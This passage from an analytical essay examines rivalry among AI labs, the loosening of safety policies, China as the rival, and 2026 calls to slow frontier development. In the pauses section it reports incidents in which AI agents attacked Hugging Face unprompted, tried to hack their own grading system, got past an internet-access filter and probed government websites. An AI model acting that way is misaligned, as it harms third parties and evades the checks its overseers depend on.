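The companies also copied each other's products, and there is much less doubt about why. Daily Sabah reports that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. After Claude Code became popular, OpenAI put more resources into Codex, its own programming tool. Dubach suggests judging the race to the top by whether safety practices spread faster than new capabilities, and thought in May 2026 that the evidence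 leaned toward capabilities.

### When rivals do not follow

A race to the top can reverse if each company sets its standard by looking at the others, because one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. Anthropic saw this danger in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote to the first RSP that it would not relax a model's safety level on the grounds that competitors' models were just as dangerous. The fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

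It allowed one exception. If "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified.

Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0 of the RSP, in October 2024. It wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, and said it would acknowledge that risk publicly and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 and wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend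 on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to ensure it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

The clauses for relaxing safeguards appeared at all three companies within about six months, faster than the safeguards themselves had. Anthropic was first to introduce both. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have reached the same conclusion independently, but if Anthropic helped to spread the frameworks, it may also have helped to spread the exceptions.

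The argument behind the clauses is stronger than it may sound, because a careful company that withholds its own model may prevent very little harm if a dangerous model is already on sale without safeguards. But risks from different companies can add up. Suppose that two equally dangerous models each carry an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Releasing the second raises the total from 10% to 19%, so its maker cannot claim that the release added no risk. The argument is strongest when both models would help the same criminals do the same thing, and weakest when the danger is that a model escapes its maker's control.

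Anthropic also revised specific promises before they became inconvenient. In 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that rule in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protection. Anthropic's reason was that the misuse it feared at this level would mostly come from many users getting round the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may well be right, but Anthropic cannot expect outsiders to take it on trust when it changed the standard so soon before having to meet it.

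After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safety measures the company will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that could help an expert team develop a new kind of biological weapon, it recommends that developers secure their models against even well-resourced attackers. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use, along with policy advice to governments.

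Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In 2023 it had said that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse its own, but it now wrote that what mattered was the combined risk from all developers.

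Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That delay lasts until Anthropic's own protections match theirs.

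Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is what Anthropic says it expects. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an 80% chance of proving that its safeguards were strong enough, the chance that all four would do so would be only about 41%. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause had a similar weakness, because it worked best when the race was nearly over.

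Anthropic did add some new obligations. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. For its most capable models, outside experts will examine the report, and they may publish their disagreements. It must also publish a Roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them, although these are "not hard commitments". Anthropic also put the race to the top into writing, by promising to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost.

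Anthropic (2026) presented the change as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone at the company, argues that the RSP had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer toward the Sirens.

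Readers had good reason to think so. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, which promised to delay AI development "if needed" so that safeguards could be ready in time. The commenter thought it would be strange if this had meant delaying only when everyone else did too. The same explanation also warned that voluntary commitments might bind only responsible developers, but this exception was much harder to notice than the promise.

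Anthropic's critics have the stronger argument about what the promise was worth. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would be expensive and rivals are close behind. A company with a comfortable lead might pause without a pledge. Anthropic had also offered its pledge as an example to others and hoped it would give the company a competitive advantage, but by 2026 Anthropic said that competition made the pledge impossible to keep.

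The best reply is that honesty about this is better than a promise the company would have broken, or kept only by convincing itself that its models were never quite dangerous enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), setting out Anthropic's case, explains that a pause by one company might also achieve little. But Hassabis said much the same about DeepMind, and if every leading company reasons this way, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations won't take effect until governments impose them. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that this is probably how they should come about. It had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

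### The Pentagon dispute

In the same weeks, Anthropic refused to relax a different set of rules, its limits on military use of Claude, and lost the Pentagon's business. Dubach recounts that Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons when the department, under Pete Hegseth, sought to renegotiate those bans. The supply-chain label that followed can do more damage than losing a contract, because other companies that work for the military may also avoid the supplier.

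OpenAI then announced an agreement to do classified work for the department, according to To Vima. OpenAI accepted lawful military use in general, but Altman said the agreement also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei did not believe the two companies had insisted on the same terms. In a message to Anthropic's staff, he called OpenAI "mendacious" and wrote that he had often seen this pattern of behaviour from Altman. In March he accused Altman of using the dispute to help OpenAI.

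The disagreement matters because if a contract forbids only what the law already forbids, the government can expand what it may do by changing the law or how it interprets the law. Anthropic wanted its restrictions to apply even to uses that the government considered lawful. The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how to defend the country, and that a private company has no mandate to overrule them.

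The dispute was a test of the race to the top, and it went badly at first. Anthropic lost the department's work over its position, and OpenAI, its main rival, took that work. If OpenAI's limits do constrain the department, Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get them, because the department had just lost one supplier over the same issue. But nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it did.

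The refusal is better evidence about Anthropic's own motives. Companies that use safety only for marketing do not usually defy the Defense Department, although Anthropic also got a lot of publicity that suited its brand. Giving up military business was a different kind of sacrifice from pausing alone, which Anthropic had just ruled out in the RSP. Anthropic could keep training stronger models without military business, but it might have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused alone.

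Anthropic sued the Trump administration, and on 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction, which restricts what the government can do while the lawsuit continues but does not decide the case. Judge Lin held that punishing the company for drawing public attention to the government's position was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and found that the government had violated the company's right to fair procedures.

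## China as the rival, and the 2026 calls to slow down

Anthropic and the Trump administration fought over how the military could use Claude, but both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In a 2026 paper about where the two countries might stand by 2028, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." When OpenAI was founded, it had argued that Google was the less careful rival, and Anthropic had later argued the same about OpenAI. By 2025 the leaders of all three companies were arguing that democracies had to win.

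Altman made this argument in a Washington Post opinion article in July 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power (Ma, 2024). "There is no third option," he added. He cited Putin's remark that the winner in AI would rule the world, which DeepMind had quoted to Alphabet's board six years earlier. In an interview with Axios (2024), Altman said the democratic world needed "to win here".

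Altman wanted better security for AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. OpenAI needed the data centres anyway. He left some room for cooperation, writing that safety norms would require an ongoing dialogue with China. But he did not consider whether democracies could go more slowly and still keep their lead, a possibility he had also left out of his 2015 email to Musk.

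Amodei described a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. He called it an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would keep advanced chips from its adversaries, use its lead in AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperated.

He gave his reasons in more detail in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, he thought it might pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a large industrial base. If China could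 not get them, he expected the United States and its allies to lead for a while, and he thought this lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

Within days, in a post for Google, Hassabis and Manyika used the competition for AI leadership to justify dropping the company's weapons pledge. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and relief from differing state laws, partly on the grounds that Chinese developers faced no such limits. OpenAI may have believed that China posed a danger, but both requests would have helped the company even without Chinese competition.

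Anthropic also gave up some business. Tarun Chhabra, who leads its national security policy, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that Anthropic had stopped serving any company in the world that was majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China. He said no other frontier company had done this (Chhabra, 2025).

### From a careless rival to a hostile one

The founders had accused their earlier rivals of being careless, untrustworthy or too commercial, but Amodei accused DeepSeek of none of these in his essay about the company. He wrote that its staff seemed like "smart, curious researchers", but that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government" which would act more aggressively if it matched the United States in AI. He was worried about who would hold the power, as Musk had been with Hassabis. As in that case, building a competing system addresses this worry better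 than it addresses the danger of a machine that nobody can control.

Anthropic's founders, who were supposed to be more careful, changed too. They had left OpenAI because they thought it mattered which American company built AGI. But if the rival is China, every American company is on the right side, including the ones whose leaders Amodei distrusts. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the entente strategy, describes a camp in AI safety that considers superintelligence inevitable and therefore wants its own "in-group", which could be a company or a country, to build it first.

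With China as the rival, it became easier to argue that somebody will build AGI anyway. American companies could in principle agree to stop, and Congress could make them, but neither has authority over China. It also became harder, at least for a company, to argue that being at the frontier brings influence. Anthropic had expected to influence other developers through its research and example, but a national lead over China mostly gives power to the American government. Anthropic had just learned from the Pentagon how little say a supplier might have in what that government does.

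These texts also contain little about whether American efforts speed up China's progress. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be doing so by pushing engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Amodei disagreed because he thought DeepSeek's savings roughly matched the industry's normal trend and that shortages were not the main reason for its innovations. The company reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, which he said was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had. If those figures are right, DeepSeek was not short enough of chips in early 2025 to be a good test of either theory.

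### Whose race is it?

Some critics think the race with China is largely a Western story. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help start one. China's official goal, which Altman cited, is to lead the world in AI by 2030. But a country can pursue that goal with factory robots and cheap chatbots, without racing to build AGI.

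The companies' decisions support the critics. Competition from other American companies reportedly hurried the launch of ChatGPT and led Google to merge its AI groups. OpenAI's lawyers said it also made the company's restructuring necessary. Even in September 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind to threaten the West's position.

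Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* also attacked the word "democratic", arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic had never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. That is a fair description of the companies, but voters can elect a government that regulates OpenAI, while people in China have no comparable way to restrain DeepSeek.

People who fear a Chinese lead do not need to show that China is already racing for AGI. By Amodei's estimate, DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so if the Chinese government decided to race, it could catch up fairly quickly. He also did not think the two countries would stay equal, because of what China could do with its industry and its army. If he is right that AI will soon speed up its own development, proof of a Chinese race might come too late for anyone to respond.

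The debate coach and writer Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he calls the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why the argument seems to leave out manufacturing, energy and alliances. Amodei did address industry in 2025, when he cited it as a reason China would win if the two countries' AI were equal. But if industry matters that much, it is less clear that a lead in AI alone would give the United States the lasting dominance he described.

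### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Similar appeals preceded Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic proposed that the leading labs coordinate to slow or pause the training of their most advanced models, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Fortune (2026) reported that the employees wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at once.

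On 12 September, four days after an Anthropic researcher resigned in a widely read protest, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

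His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
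3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The only step Anthropic took alone was hosting evaluators on site, and a company can do that while training models as fast as before. Amodei also wrote that pacing meant companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they are, not that they should halt training or technical progress.

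Amodei dismissed the calls that began in 2023 for a pause, arguing that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Legg had made a similar argument in 2011. Amodei now thought current models could teach researchers enough, and that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

### What the essay says about China

Amodei insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during the slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and measures to prevent distillation, in which companies train their own models on a frontier model's answers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen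 its lead at the same time.

The two requests are more compatible than that suggests. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and Chinese labs keep to their present pace. If the Americans delay a dangerous level of capability by more than nine months, a Chinese lab will reach it first. Stopping for nine months or working at half speed for eighteen would use up the whole lead. Amodei wanted a year or two, but his own estimate of DeepSeek's position in early 2025 implied a lead of less than a year. The rest would have to come from holding China back or reaching an agreement with it, so he asked for both. He would gain more time if Chinese labs advance partly by copying American models, because slowing the American labs would then slow the Chinese ones too.

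An agreement would be hard to reach while Amodei was also asking for chip controls. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, quoted the essay's phrases "grave danger" and "militarily existential" in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such descriptions. Amodei has called his position on China "hawkish", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes.

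The New Indian Express article compares the essay with a formal model from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two competitors each decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on how far apart they are, how large the winner's prize is, how sure they are that it exists, and how bad it would be to lose control of AI. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth outcome, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

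Amodei was planning for Subversion, and his remedy was to cut off the laggard's chips. According to the article, Subversion ends in the model when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, Amodei should have written more about sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing. The writer counted one sentence on that and three paragraphs on chips. Chips probably make some difference, though, because a laggard with little chance of catching up has less to gain from sprinting, however little it fears an accident.

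Amodei proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a joint ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. One was a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Cold War treaties on strategic missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but as the article points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The nuclear powers had the same problem in 1963, when they banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground ones. This is a good reason to start with smaller agreements or with inspectors, because a speed limit without inspection would mainly restrain whichever side was honest.

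### Endorsements and the charge of a cartel

Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. Altman had accepted its first step, and Musk had not mentioned a specific policy.

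According to a 15 September ETV Bharat report, however, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his company's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was in effect saying that each company could decide for itself when to wait. This works for accidents that would mostly hurt the company responsible, but less well when a company expects its rivals to use the delay to overtake it, which is the problem Amodei wanted to solve.

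Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. The companies' leaders had spent two years telling Washington that it had to win the race against China. Trump used their argument to conclude that America should not slow down, which left them in a weak position to object.

Critics could call the plan's second step a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that they could do this legally. The New Indian Express article cited the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Outlook India noted that the timing was awkward, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

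A limit on the most advanced models would be unusual for a cartel, though, because it would restrict the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. The charge is stronger against the rest of the plan. Controls on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese competitors while the Americans slowed down, and Anthropic could meet expensive requirements for evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up could. Whether the plan protects the public or the leading companies would depend on who wrote the limits and whether they also applied to less advanced models.

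### Pauses and releases

OpenAI had already paused some of its work. Axios reported in August that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

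Anthropic did much the same. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. He could answer that Anthropic developed these models carefully, and that a slower pace never meant stopping releases. But a rival who read his essay and then saw Opus 5.5 would have had little reason to slow down.

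On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the same week but restricted access at first.

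OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals, and gave up a planned release to do so. This is evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for one company to pause alone. But OpenAI was also responding to its own accidents. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop, even if it doesn't care about the race. OpenAI chose when to stop and would choose when to restart, and it did not promise slower progress afterwards.

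Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in the summer so that the company could comply with export controls. In September Anthropic was still at the frontier, and so was OpenAI after its first pause. A leading company can evidently lose a few weeks without falling behind. The case against one company pausing alone is much stronger for the year or two that Amodei wanted, and no company has tried a pause that long.

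### The evaluators arrive

The first of Amodei's three steps has begun. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the model-testing nonprofit, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access did not include customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined cuts, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed.

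These terms are better than those Anthropic seems to have wanted at first. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Its other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses all of its evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose its government examiners.

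In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with paperwork. Glass.ai had counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, or about twenty for each evaluator, though the company called that count too low. Another specialist, John Strand, called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" people had been asking for. Six people who can read internal messages could well catch a broken promise, though they could not check every training run.

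According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, OpenAI had promised a similar scheme. Six companies, including Google and Meta, had also signed a voluntary White House agreement on independent evaluation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised the labs for letting evaluators in, but wrote that the promise of employee-level access had not entirely "survived contact with reality", because the companies had intellectual property to protect.

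Mowshowitz was responding to a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November (Amodei, 2026). It proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could take over its own development, and control the pace of frontier development. Amodei welcomed a new hotline through which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other, a small start on his third step. Mowshowitz also reports Amodei's view that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In 2025 Amodei had written about the lead as something to protect and extend, but he was now prepared to give up some of it for safety.

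He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He also said that AI would bring great benefits and that he believed it could be built safely, and he promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China and everyone else. If he would, China is the obstacle, and the hotline and the talks with Beijing matter more than anything Anthropic can do alone. Otherwise, he opposes a pause for reasons that no agreement with China could remove.

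## Whether the founders believed the story

Amodei called for a slower pace two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and some commentators decided that the warnings were meant to push up the price. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) describes several versions of this suspicion, in which the companies are calling their products dangerous to make them sound powerful, distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism, or seeking rules that would leave AI to a few big firms. Alexander, who had criticized OpenAI's openness in 2015, thinks they are all "clearly false".

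The founders may have believed the story. They may also have told it because it brought them staff, customers or helpful laws. Or the job may lead whoever runs a frontier company to tell the story and probably to believe it. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person.

The story also combines the belief that AI could be catastrophic with the belief that the founders should therefore build it themselves. Nearly all the evidence that they were sincere concerns the danger rather than the decision to build.

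### Fears from before the companies

In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a strategy debate between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that the company's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared that companies would compete to build AGI first and neglect safety. "Can we make them cooperate as well?" he asked. "My hope is that we can."

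Page Hedley, the policy adviser whose plan for cooperation Brockman saw as a way to raise money, has since described the episode under his own name, so the account does not rest only on unnamed sources. In a New Yorker passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could win.

So Amodei was worried about both AI and a race to build it years before he had a company to promote. But in 2017 his remedy was a coalition of labs, and four years later he started another lab.

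Legg had also warned of human extinction before DeepMind existed. The evidence about Altman is weaker, because in the 2015 emails he was asking for help from Elon Musk, who was rich and already afraid of AI.

Many researchers with no company to promote share the fear. Alexander cites a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the average answer was 18% and the median 10%, so some respondents gave much higher figures.

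Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried people may have been more willing to reply. The true share of those contacted who have this fear could therefore be well below half. It would be only about one in twenty if everyone who ignored the survey thought the risk negligible, but that is very unlikely.

Alexander's individual examples are less independent than he suggests. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the danger at 10% to 50%, worked for Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn people about it. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later gave even odds of doom soon after human-level AI, but in September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yoshua Bengio is a better example because he had no major AI company behind him. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs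 a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so people with AI to sell don't always sound alarmed about it.

Some of the people who left were also willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

All this makes the founders' fear unsurprising. It doesn't show what any one of them believed, but people who assume the fear must be a pose have to explain why so many others share it without being paid to.

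### The Palisade interviews

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the three companies. The employees said their fears were sincere and not marketing, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%.

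The most useful testimony came from Vishal Maini, formerly of Google DeepMind, who said that when he joined, nobody at any level was allowed to talk about human extinction in external communication. Herbst (2026) remarks in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that marketing departments do not usually ban their most effective message. If Maini is right, DeepMind was not using extinction to sell its work at that time, whatever it did later.

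But if a company's leaders thought their work might kill everyone, banning employees from saying so would not have been especially honourable, because it would have kept something important from the public. Google had commercial reasons to avoid alarming people. Hassabis did sign a public statement in 2023, along with Altman and Amodei, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

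Palisade's sample is not a fair cross-section, as the organization admits. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. SMARTmania adds that only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic and that Palisade had recorded ten more interviews it had not yet published. Palisade is also an advocacy group and was still looking for a sceptic willing to appear. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because the lab was paying her.

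The interviews are good evidence that some people inside the companies are frightened, but they are poor evidence of how many are, and they show little about the founders. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* had already reported such fears in 2024. It described a government-commissioned report whose writers had heard private worries from lab staff. Many of those employees expected to lose influence at work if they spoke publicly, so they were not voicing their worries to impress the public.

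Other insiders disagree about their leaders. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. By November, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic suspected that their leaders cared too much about winning to worry about safety. Axios reported this from more than two dozen anonymous interviews, which are summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). Both views can be right, because a leader can be more worried than his staff and also more determined to win.

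### What the story was worth

Anthropic has profited from looking careful. The Wall Street Journal account in To Vima connects Anthropic's "healthy alternative" brand strategy with a Super Bowl campaign that attacked OpenAI, without naming it, for putting advertisements in its chatbot. The commercials had little to do with catastrophe, but they relied on the same contrast between a company viewers could trust and one they could not.

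In July 2026 Anthropic went further with a commercial about asking "hard questions". Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, interpreted it as the headline says. Alexander argues that a corporate plot to scare people would be "incredibly dumb", but Anthropic evidently thought some customers would like a company that talked about AI's dangers.

A reputation for safety also helps a company hire. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic early in 2026, partly because Anthropic was known for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's reputation for safety had therefore helped it hire someone who made its models more powerful.

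This gives employees some leverage. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. That fear can be enough to make a company behave well, at least while its staff are watching and could work elsewhere.

Staff numbers are one way to compare the reputation with the effort behind it. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, or about 3.4%. The firm counted broadly, including temporary research fellows, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" who might be doing safety work, according to the columnist in Mint.

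Three of the companies said the count was too low, but even if the true total were three times as high, only about one employee in ten would be working on safety. Still, staff numbers are a weak measure of belief, because a small group can do important work. The columnist points out that about a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of its work on protein folding.

A better measure would have been OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year.

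The companies could also gain from the laws they ask for. Wiblin reports that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a court in Washington accepted it. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents.

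These parts of the draft would mostly leave the existing leaders freer, which doesn't quite fit the usual suspicion that large companies want regulation to shut out small competitors. A company with that aim would want rules that only a large company could afford to follow. Anthropic also had a respectable reason to want courts involved. The Trump administration had just punished it over the Pentagon contract, and an official who could stop its training at will might do so for political reasons. But the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's appeals for strong outside control, and circulating it quietly made it look worse.

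Self-interest explains much of how the companies present the danger and which remedies they prefer, but it explains much less well why Legg and Amodei were talking about the danger when they had nothing to sell.

### Two essays and four moves

The founders may have learned to see the world this way because of their position, rather than inventing the story or arriving at it independently. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) makes a version of this case by comparing an essay by Altman with one by Amodei.

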